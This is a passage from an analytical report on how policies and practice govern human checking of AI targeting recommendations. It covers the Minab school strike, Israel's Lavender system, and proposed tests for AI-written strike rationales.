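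President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026. The update was due in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the department would manage the risks if a new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. He also asked about systems that recommend targets. Congress has separately enacted a provision on notification of waivers to the directive, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

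### The principle of traceability

The defence secretary adopted the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. They cover more than the directive because they apply to all of the department's AI, including decision support. The "responsible" principle requires personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care. The "traceable" principle requires them to have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and data sources and documentation that they can audit.

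This comes closer than anything else in current American policy to requiring explanation, but it concerns the technology in general. The officer with the warehouse might know how engineers trained Maven's image recognition and which databases feed it, and still not know that this label rests on one six-year-old entry. The phrase "auditable data sources" doesn't clearly require that she be able to trace each label to its origin, though it could be read that way, and it certainly doesn't require that she be able to do so before the strike.

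The principles still formally apply, because the 2023 directive repeats them and requires AI in weapons to follow them. But on 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, issued a new AI strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Its projects include a network of AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also ordered that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang takes to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

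### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, binds the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with a national security role. It covers all AI, including decision support. Agencies must ensure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and commanders remain accountable for meeting their obligations on lawful surveillance, free speech and civil liberties.

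No clause requires a person to examine a recommendation or a system to explain one. "Verification" is used in the engineering sense of testing that a system meets its specification. "Controllability" is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action, a form of supervision that can come too late to save people in a targeted building.

The memorandum also rescinded its predecessor, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and the accompanying guidance. That guidance was more specific about recommendations. It barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested the system and trained personnel oversaw it. It also barred them from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning readers of this. Governments rarely dictate what readers of an AI product must be told,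 as the second rule did. Trump's memorandum orders a new governance policy and a classified annex, so similar rules may exist out of public view, but outsiders cannot assume that they do.

### The unpublished targeting doctrine

Joint targeting doctrine sets out how American forces choose what to attack, so decision support falls within its scope. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The new edition is unclassified but unpublished, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and NDTV carried its report.

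The doctrine describes current practice as "in the loop", with a human initiating actions. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop, and adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

The doctrine also warns that forces must "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting states that automation cannot replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but, according to Bloomberg, does not supply them.

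The paper also predicts that AI will help with checking, by comparing target data from several platforms to corroborate it. This would be an independent check only if the platforms collected their data separately, as two satellites would if they photographed the warehouse on the same morning. Two databases that copied the same old entry could not corroborate each other. A more promising idea, which targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg, is to compare target data automatically with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to review.

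A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine because the official was describing current practice and the new chapter is about the future. The official did not explain which decisions count as critical.

### What Congress may add

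The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a much fuller set of rules in June 2026, in its draft of the annual defence bill for fiscal 2027. By Liang's account, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona promoted that second phrase, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report. The draft goes on to list what the systems it covers must have:

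- supervision by human operators, with ways to intervene or stop the system;
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
- adequate monitoring data for the people in charge;
- records of "target selection data and logic".

The last item would be new, and investigators would welcome it after a bad strike. It would help the person approving the strike only if she can open the record before approving it, and if the "logic" in it is the actual basis for the selection rather than an explanation the software generated afterwards. The committee also wants a repository of failures and near misses. If the repository included rejected target nominations, it could begin to show how often people catch mistakes.

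The draft may also cover decision support. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the draft would forbid the military to use AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but does not detail what that judgment would involve, so an officer who signed a plan after only glancing at it could argue that she had met the requirement.

None of this is law. The House passed a less detailed version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. It would require the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but would leave it more discretion. The Senate has not taken up its committee's bill since a procedural vote failed in July. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported on 17 November that staff from the two armed services committees were negotiating a compromise, and that both bills would expire on 3 January 2027 if Congress did not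 finish. Even if the bills expire, the provisions could well return, because Democrats won both chambers in November and Jack Reed, whose bill with Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate language, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

### Anthropic and requirements by contract

A company that sells a model can also set conditions on its use, and in early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over such conditions. Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The company held that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted terms that permitted any lawful use. It held that the law and its own policies already set the limits, and that a supplier should not add others.

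Anthropic rejected the new terms in February. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, a label meant to keep its products out of defence work, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Liang calls the measures unprecedented. Anthropic sued. In the first rulings that spring, a judge in California blocked the measures in her case, but an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation. Claude was still used during the Iran war while the Pentagon moved to other models.

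Anthropic's limit would have done little to help the officer in the warehouse case. A model that helps to nominate a building as a target, or writes the one-page report recommending a strike, is not a fully autonomous weapon as long as someone approves the result. Claude could do such work in Iran without either side changing its position. The two sides were arguing about whether a person must make the final decision. As far as their terms are known, neither side's covered how well that person must examine the model's output.

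OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the dispute and published some of its terms. The Pentagon may not use OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. OpenAI has said that this refers to the policies in force at the time, so the limit would still apply if the department later relaxed its directive. If so, the contract keeps the directive's vague requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

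The June memorandum makes it harder for any supplier to follow Anthropic's example. Agencies must ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend, and must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. They may grant exceptions for up to a year. The same clause also bars companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help the people who check recommendations, because a supplier should not be able to replace the model they were trained on without anyone in government noticing. The memorandum does not specify whether anyone must tell the user.

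### Britain, NATO and China

Britain's rules are in JSP 936, a joint service publication that the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It binds the ministry and the armed forces. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, JSP 936's standard is "appropriate human oversight". The publication implements a 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, which refers to "context-appropriate human involvement". Both documents apply to AI throughout defence, including software that only advises.

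The 2022 policy comes closer than most to requiring verifiable recommendations. Its principle of understanding requires the relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems "and their outputs", and designers must build in the means for them to do so. The policy acknowledges that some machine learning is hard to explain fully, so it accepts an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies those formally responsible. This is sensible, because a person can often check an output against other evidence without understanding the model. The weakness of this standard is that the people who must be satisfied also want the system to work.

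NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are political commitments by the allies and cover AI applications in general. One calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. Another, on explainability and traceability, requires AI applications to be appropriately understandable and transparent. Review methods and validation by NATO or national authorities count towards this requirement, so an ally could claim to comply by certifying a system in advance, even if the officer who uses it sees only a label and a score.

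In a December 2021 paper on military uses of AI, China called on states to keep relevant weapon systems under human control and ensure that people can suspend them at any time. In a 2022 paper, it distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations. A weapon that people can switch off would therefore fall outside the definition. Both papers concern weapons, and neither covers what an officer should do with a list of targets generated by software. They also give outsiders little idea of the rules that Chinese units actually follow.

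### Declarations and summits

The United States launched the non-binding Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. American officials have said it covers decision support. Endorsing states agree to ensure that relevant personnel exercise appropriate care and that defence staff can audit a system's methods, data sources and documentation. They should also train people who use AI or approve its use to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias, but the declaration does not address how screen design could reduce that risk.

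The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced similar texts. The first, in The Hague in 2023, ended with a call to action that both the United States and China supported. The second, in Seoul in 2024, adopted a blueprint that went further on explanation than most government policies do. It states that relevant personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace the outputs of military AI, and that work on explainability should continue. China did not endorse it. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did. Support has shrunk as the texts have become more detailed, though the change of government in Washington probably contributed at least as much to the decline.

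In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance, and it covers only the decision itself. An AI system could still assess whether an incoming attack is real, and a president with ten minutes to decide would rely heavily on that assessment. The first version of the Political Declaration, which the US State Department published in February 2023, called for human involvement in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as executing it. The final version left that passage out.

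### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, is the main forum for negotiating rules on autonomous weapons. In 2019 its members agreed on guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. A group of governmental experts has since worked on a draft text. The 2025 version called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the use of such weapons and for measures to reduce automation bias among operators. That September, 42 states issued a joint statement supporting a move to negotiations.

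At the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, the Turkish broadcaster Anews reported. Some countries rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to *Banner Brief*, Banner and Backbone's newsletter of collected press reports.

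About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press, an Afghan news agency. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, and the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The United States had proposed five more years of work towards a non-binding text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding instrument remains possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN committee the month before.

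Even a binding protocol might not cover decision-support systems. The experts' draft describes an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage a target without a human user intervening in those tasks. An officer who approves each target is intervening, however briefly. A state could therefore comply fully even if its targeting staff approved every recommendation without checking it.

### What the human must be shown

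The table leaves out the House bill, the company contracts, and the rescinded 2024 guidance. Its last column covers anything a person must see or understand, even in general terms.

| Text | Force | Covers decision support? | Human role | What the person must see or understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon | Apparently only inside weapons | Judgment over the use of force | System status; data sources that staff can explain |
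| US principles, 2020 | Pentagon policy | Yes | Judgment and care | The technology and its methods |
| US targeting doctrine, 2026 | Guides US forces | Yes | Oversight, perhaps only monitoring in future | Nothing in the reported passages |
| NSPM-11 | Binds US agencies | Yes | Accountable commanders | Nothing specific |
| Senate defence bill | Not law | In planning attacks | Judgment and ultimate responsibility | Monitoring data |
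| UK policy and JSP 936 | Binds UK defence | Yes | Oversight | Systems and their outputs |
| NATO principles | Political | Yes | Judgment, care and responsibility | "Understandable" applications |
| China's 2021 paper | Political | No | Control of weapons | Nothing specific |
| Political Declaration | Political | Yes | Appropriate care | Capabilities and limits, through training |
| Seoul blueprint | Political | Yes | Involvement and responsibility | Outputs, which staff can explain and trace |
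| Biden–Xi statement | Political | No | Control of nuclear use | Nothing specific |
| Geneva experts' draft, 2025 | Undecided | No | Judgement and control | Measures against automation bias, but no set information |

All twelve texts give a human some role, if one counts the accountability of commanders in the June memorandum. Only the British policy and the Seoul blueprint, which is not binding, clearly extend the demand for understanding to a system's outputs. In their public wording, none of the twelve lists what a person must be shown when approving a target, such as the source of the nomination, the date of the evidence or any contrary evidence. Even if the officer who approved the strike on the flour had proper training, a clear display and full authority to refuse, most of these texts contain nothing else that would have helped her.

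## How are recommendations checked in practice, and where has checking failed?

American policy specifies little about what an officer must see before approving a target, but American forces have a long routine for checking targets. Most of it is in the 2018 joint targeting doctrine and a companion method for estimating harm to civilians. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike on the school in Minab, summarises the doctrine as a cycle of six phases. The full routine is for targets that planners choose in advance, while troops who come under fire use a much shorter version.

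### The checks on a planned target

Suppose the flour warehouse is on a list for a war that may start next month, so nobody has to decide in eleven minutes. The listing would go through roughly eight checks.

In target development, intelligence analysts use satellite images, intercepted signals and older records to work out what a building is, what the enemy uses it for and why destroying it would matter. An analyst who sees bakery vans in a recent image will probably drop the warehouse as a target. If she copies the old entry instead, she is breaking the rules. Just Security reads the doctrine as requiring officers to keep target data current and review intelligence from all sources, and as forbidding them to simply accept an inherited label.

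Next, in vetting, other intelligence specialists, often from several agencies, judge whether the evidence supports the description. They can catch a weak source, wrong coordinates or a building whose use has changed, so vetting is the check that should prevent a strike on the warehouse. But if they have nothing except the same six-year-old entry, they can only confirm that the analyst copied it correctly.

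Operations staff and lawyers then validate the target. They ask whether hitting it would serve the commander's aims, and whether the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how troops may use force) allow it. The warehouse passes both checks because it is listed as a weapons store.

Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies and other places that forces may not attack. This catches a protected building nominated by mistake only if someone has already recognized what it is and put it on the list. A school that opens in an old barracks could stay off the list for years.

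To estimate collateral damage, trained specialists measure the distance from the target to the nearest homes, work out how far the weapon's blast would reach, and estimate how many people are likely to be nearby at that hour. They can catch a bomb that is too large for the area, but a wrong label on the target can make their estimate too low. Just Security points out that an officer who took the Minab school for an empty military building might have expected hardly any civilian casualties.

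American doctrine also places a military lawyer at each level of command. She can catch a misreading of the law or an excessive estimate of harm, and she can ask when anyone last looked at the building. But she normally works from the folder the analysts prepared.

The commander, or an officer he has delegated the decision to, then approves or refuses. He may know things the analysts don't, for example that the plan changed on Wednesday, but he usually sees only a summary of each target.

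Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that people review the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. During the attack, a pilot with a camera may still see children and hold off, but a ship's crew launching a cruise missile at a set of coordinates doesn't see the target.

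People check what the building is today only during development, vetting and the last look. The no-strike list can help if someone has recorded the building's current use on it. In the other four checks, people mostly accept the analysts' description, so adding more checks of that kind would do little to prevent an error in the warehouse case.

### The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), an NPR interview about an investigation by Drop Site News, reports at least 156 deaths, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian officials now put the total at 168.

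The school stood next to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, in a building that had once belonged to the base. According to Just Security, the building was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, its watchtowers were removed and three public entrances were opened. The walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had an online presence for years.

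After the first missile struck, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to pick them up. The second missile hit that room. Early accounts described three impacts, but most later ones describe two missiles.

### What officials told reporters

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* gives the fullest account of how the school became a target. Its main sources are officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who asked not to be named. They described small failures that built up, rather than one disastrous decision.

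The Defense Intelligence Agency had classified the building as part of the base, and nobody corrected the entry after the school opened. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes to the site and logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting. Those remarks were a clue that the entry was wrong, but more than six years later the people choosing targets still used the uncorrected entry.

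In late February the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault, and the attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Guard's navy was high on US Central Command's list. The school site went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. It is unclear how much of that recommendation came from the software and how much from the staff. In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and the officials said Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes.

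Some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence, for reasons that are unclear. Two people who know Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that the government has primary responsibility for data quality, but that users often come to understand a tool differently from how its contract describes it. A check can then be skipped without anyone deciding to drop it, because staff assume the software has checked the date while the company assumes the staff have.

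Palantir says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has nevertheless added a function to Maven since the strike. According to a person familiar with the work, the function rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that would disqualify it, and flags errors that human reviewers may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies.

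That sounds like the check that some staff thought they already had, but one unnamed source's mention of "some anomalies" doesn't show how many wrong targets the function missed or how many of its alarms were false. If the function searches only the main database, it might notice that an entry is old, but it would not find the analyst's note. And if staff come to rely on it, a target it fails to flag may get less scrutiny than before.

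The US military has sharply cut one human check on its strikes, the teams that work to prevent civilian harm. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021 because of a misidentification. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and worked out less risky ways to strike. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut a number of the teams by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

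Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this to the cuts and to a decision not to involve the group in planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. It's uncertain whether one would have raised doubts, but it seems to have had a fair chance, because people mapping the civilians around a naval base would have had reason to look closely at the building with the playground.

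### What the UN mission concluded

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts who report to the UN Human Rights Council, said in findings published in September 2026 that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and that the strike was a war crime. The mission cannot convict anyone, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) notes that the same mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to dismiss the experts as advocates for Tehran.

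MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians* reports that the mission's evidence included media reports of the preliminary American inquiry, which had found US forces responsible, and the fact that only the United States among the warring parties has Tomahawks. The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", not hit by a missile meant for the base, partly because survivors said it was struck twice. It found the building clearly identifiable as a school and had no information that anyone used it for military purposes.

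According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it. The officials' account above does not include this reason for the strike. Both accounts could be true, because planners may have believed that a commander was in what they took to be a Guard building. If so, they needed to verify both the commander's presence and the building's use.

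The mission found that the failure to update the intelligence went beyond negligence. It said the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly, committing the crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Although the missiles hit the building they were aimed at, the law also treats an attack as indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. The mission may have reasoned that an attacker who is reckless about what a building is has not done so. It reached the same conclusion about a strike that day on a sports complex in Lamerd, which the US military denies carrying out.

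### What remains unpublished

The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon also delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike.

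The House version of the defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks to compel its release. An Iranian vice president has said that Tehran has submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik of a report by Iran's Press TV.

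A full report could settle several points on which outsiders now depend on unnamed officials: what warnings the planners had about old entries, what Maven displayed for the site, whether anyone looked at a recent image in the last two days, and who approved the strike.

### Was it human error?

Citing former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, Albergotti argued in March that AI has been blamed for human mistakes. The Minab compound was a fixed site, probably on a US list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets. People failed to notice the new walls in the images. They also missed public information about the school, or never added it to the database. The school appeared even in a scan of Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far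 more information than people can.

NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) quoted a former CIA director who believed that a human had made the decision and that AI had helped with targeting.

Albergotti is probably right about where the error came from. Nothing made public so far suggests that software mistook a school for a naval building. A person originally classified the site correctly, and other people later failed to update the entry. But Albergotti was writing months before officials described staff who relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to catch stale data. The software could still have contributed to the failure, because staff who believe a system has checked a record are less likely to check it themselves. Just Security raises a similar possibility, that a tool may make an old error look like a confident analytical judgment.

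Albergotti's point about what AI could do also supports using it differently. Software that compared old and new images of every building on the list, without waiting for a person to notice something odd, might well have identified the school.

### Did the United States do everything feasible to verify?

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and on the known facts the United States did not. The building had been a school for about a decade, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls and a football pitch. The United States also chose the day of the attack. Just Security, writing before the UN mission reported, found it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data on a fixed site like this one with the duty to verify.

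Lack of time is probably the best defence for not checking the entry, but it is a weak one, because the entry had been wrong for years and staff could have checked it long before the war. Planners wanted to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which meant hitting a great many targets at once, and they might have lost the element of surprise by waiting. But if they could not check every building before 28 February, they could have left the unchecked ones for later.

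American practice also makes allowance for an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed that the target was lawful. The officers at Central Command may well have been sincere, but whether their belief was reasonable depends on what they could have found out. The analyst's note was in a system they may never have used, but recent images were for sale to anyone. The officers reportedly drew up coordinates without comparing the old data with current images.

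The staff cuts make it harder to say what was feasible. An officer can only use the reviewers she has, so she may have done all she could with one reviewer instead of the previous ten. But it would be strange if a government could reduce its own duty by dismissing the people who carried it out, so the more sensible reading is that the state is still responsible even if the officer is excused.

The mission also claimed that the United States knew of a substantial risk. The 2019 analyst had noticed changes to the site, and senior people presumably knew that old target data can be wrong. But no public account identifies one person who knew that the building might be a school and decided to strike it. The United States could be responsible as a state for what its various parts knew, but a court trying an individual would need proof of what that person knew.

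Just Security therefore argues that a prosecution under the Rome Statute is unlikely to succeed, and suggests the American military offence of dereliction of duty instead, which does not require intent to hit a school. Prosecutors would have to show that a particular service member had a duty, such as keeping the entry current, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, if only through carelessness. This offence fits the facts better than a war crime does, though a junior analyst might be charged while those who set the pace and cut the staff are not.

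Attackers must call off a strike once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian, so it also matters whether anyone looked at the site, or could have looked, between the first and second missile impacts.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

The public argument over Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza has been about how long people looked at each target. Israel's Gospel system proposes buildings as targets, while Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), published by +972 Magazine with the Hebrew outlet Local Call, is the main account of Lavender and draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

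They told him that Lavender had at one stage marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90 percent of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army gave officers general permission to adopt its lists without having to examine the raw intelligence behind each name. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

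Checking that a suspect was male would catch one kind of error, since a woman's voice on the suspect's phone meant the system had probably marked the wrong person. But Abraham's sources said that Lavender also marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name with a fighter or had been given a fighter's old phone. Many of these people were men, and the check would have missed all of those men whether the officer spent 20 seconds or an hour on it.

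The Israeli army denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom troops may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives.

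Later reporting also casts doubt on whether the target's sex was the only thing checked. Elizabeth Dwoskin of the Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army's rules had called for two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one when the war began. Even one piece would be more of a check than listening for a man's voice.

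Both accounts could be true, because the army described what its rules require and the officer described what he did. Some units may have followed the rules while others did not. The 20-second figure is the officer's estimate of his own work during one period of the war, and shouldn't be taken as an average for Israeli targeting. There is no comparable account of how long reviews took for Gospel. The army has not published how many of either system's recommendations its analysts rejected, which would be better evidence of how they checked them than the time they spent.

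### The check that was missing

The Minab error came from outdated information, which seems quite different from Lavender's wrong guesses about people. If the school had been on the target list for years, the problem was probably not that one officer had too little time to check it.

In both cases, though, people seem to have gone without the check that would have brought in new evidence. At Minab, that meant looking at a recent image or having the civilian-harm team review the target. In Gaza, if the officers are right, it meant examining the intelligence behind the score. The remaining approvals relied on the faulty record or score. A commander at Central Command, or a lawyer advising him, could have reviewed the folder conscientiously and still failed to stop the strike on the school.

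Similar failures occurred before this software existed. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, the United States mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency and bombed it, killing three Chinese journalists. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that officers had used a faulty method to locate the agency, and that the databases used to check the target still listed the embassy at its old address. Reviewers therefore found no protected building listed at the site. Before the attack, an intelligence officer told colleagues he doubted that the building was the arms agency, but the strike went ahead.

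## What would a system have to show to explain its reasoning coherently?

A written explanation would have helped at Minab or in Belgrade only if it had exposed the weak point in the evidence. The British policy and the Seoul blueprint call for outputs that people can understand. That standard is loose enough that a fluent paragraph could meet it, so an officer also needs tests that a bad explanation would fail.

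### A rationale that reads well

Suppose a system nominates a warehouse as an ammunition store, and a language model writes up the case for striking it. (The building is invented, and is not the flour warehouse of the earlier example.)

> We assess with high confidence that Warehouse 14 is an ammunition store supporting the enemy's 3rd Brigade. Multiple sources report military use of the site. Recent imagery shows a fenced compound, a wide loading bay and regular truck traffic, consistent with the movement of munitions. The brigade's barracks are four kilometres away. Destroying the building would limit the brigade's ability to sustain artillery fire. No protected sites are within 300 metres. We recommend a strike.

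In this explanation, "multiple sources" could mean two or ten, "recent" could mean last night or last spring, and trucks and a fence are also consistent with a furniture depot. Most readers would still accept it because it opens with the conclusion, gives evidence and a military purpose, and mentions civilians.

SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft* describes the same problem in AI-written intelligence assessments. They can have the right structure and the usual phrases about confidence, yet leave the reader unable to tell which source supports which sentence. When a human analyst wrote the assessment, a reviewer could at least ask her about her sources. The article doesn't measure how often AI-written assessments have this problem. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the CIA has produced an intelligence report using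 AI with no human involvement. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has said analysts are still experimenting with how to validate and cite what AI gives them.

The problem grows as a system merges more analyses into one output. The ICRC warns that merging can leave the user to decide only whether to trust the system at all.

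### The standard for human analysts

American intelligence analysts already have to meet a written standard for explaining their reasoning. Research from the National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes among those that expressed confidence without explaining it. That estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led Congress to require, in 2004, that the agencies' products be evaluated, including on how well they express uncertainty. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the standard as Directive 203 in 2007. The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), amended slightly in 2022.

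Under the directive, an analyst must identify her sources and describe what affects their quality, such as how old the information is and whether it is still current. She must distinguish information from assumptions and judgments, and explain what follows if an important assumption proves wrong. She must also assess plausible alternatives, acknowledge significant contrary information and support every judgment with "coherent reasoning". Where appropriate, she should name indicators that would change the judgment.

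The directive gives words for likelihood fixed meanings. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 percent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. It defines confidence separately, as the quality of the basis for a judgment, and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The rationale for Warehouse 14 gives a high confidence level but no likelihood that the warehouse contains ammunition.

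A companion directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, calls for enough sourcing information to let readers find the sources themselves, without exhaustive lists.

Directive 203 does not mention target nominations, so a yellow box on a Maven screen may well fall outside it. Analysts can also follow the directive without thinking, and The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* warns that they can end up meeting its standards just for show. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, criticised the scale that officials use to grade products against those standards. The directive is still a fair benchmark for software because it was written for people.

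### Tests that a rationale can fail

Most of the tests below have a counterpart in Directive 203. The main exception is the test concerning the rule, which matters here because a target nomination leads to a legal decision.

| Test | The rationale fails if | Counterpart in Directive 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | A claim has no source, or the source has no date | Describe sources, including their age and currency |
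| Inference | A step depends on an assumption that the rationale leaves out | State assumptions that bridge important gaps |
| Rule | It names no rule, or skips a fact that the rule requires | None |
| Contrary evidence | It omits known evidence against the conclusion, or a plausible innocent explanation | Acknowledge contrary information and assess alternatives |
| Uncertainty | It gives no likelihood, or its likelihoods prove wrong over many cases | Use the fixed terms and explain the uncertainty |
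| Rewording | The same facts get a different answer when someone rephrases the question | Only in part: be internally consistent and explain changes of judgment |
| Reversal | It names no fact that would overturn the recommendation, or that fact makes no difference when someone enters it | Name indicators that would alter the judgment |

An officer can check the sourcing, the inferences and the rule by reading a single rationale. She can also see whether it mentions contrary evidence, but not whether the files contain more. Testing uncertainty, rewording and reversal requires experiments, which someone should run before the system goes into use.

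To check a system's stated uncertainty, testers would collect all the nominations it had marked as 90 percent likely and find out what the buildings were. If only 60 in 100 were correct, its likelihoods are badly calibrated, however well each rationale reads. In wartime the results will be incomplete, because investigators cannot get inside most of the buildings. Good calibration is also not enough on its own. If 30 percent of all candidate buildings are real ammunition stores, a system that gives every candidate a likelihood of 30 percent is perfectly calibrated but useless for identifying which ones are stores.

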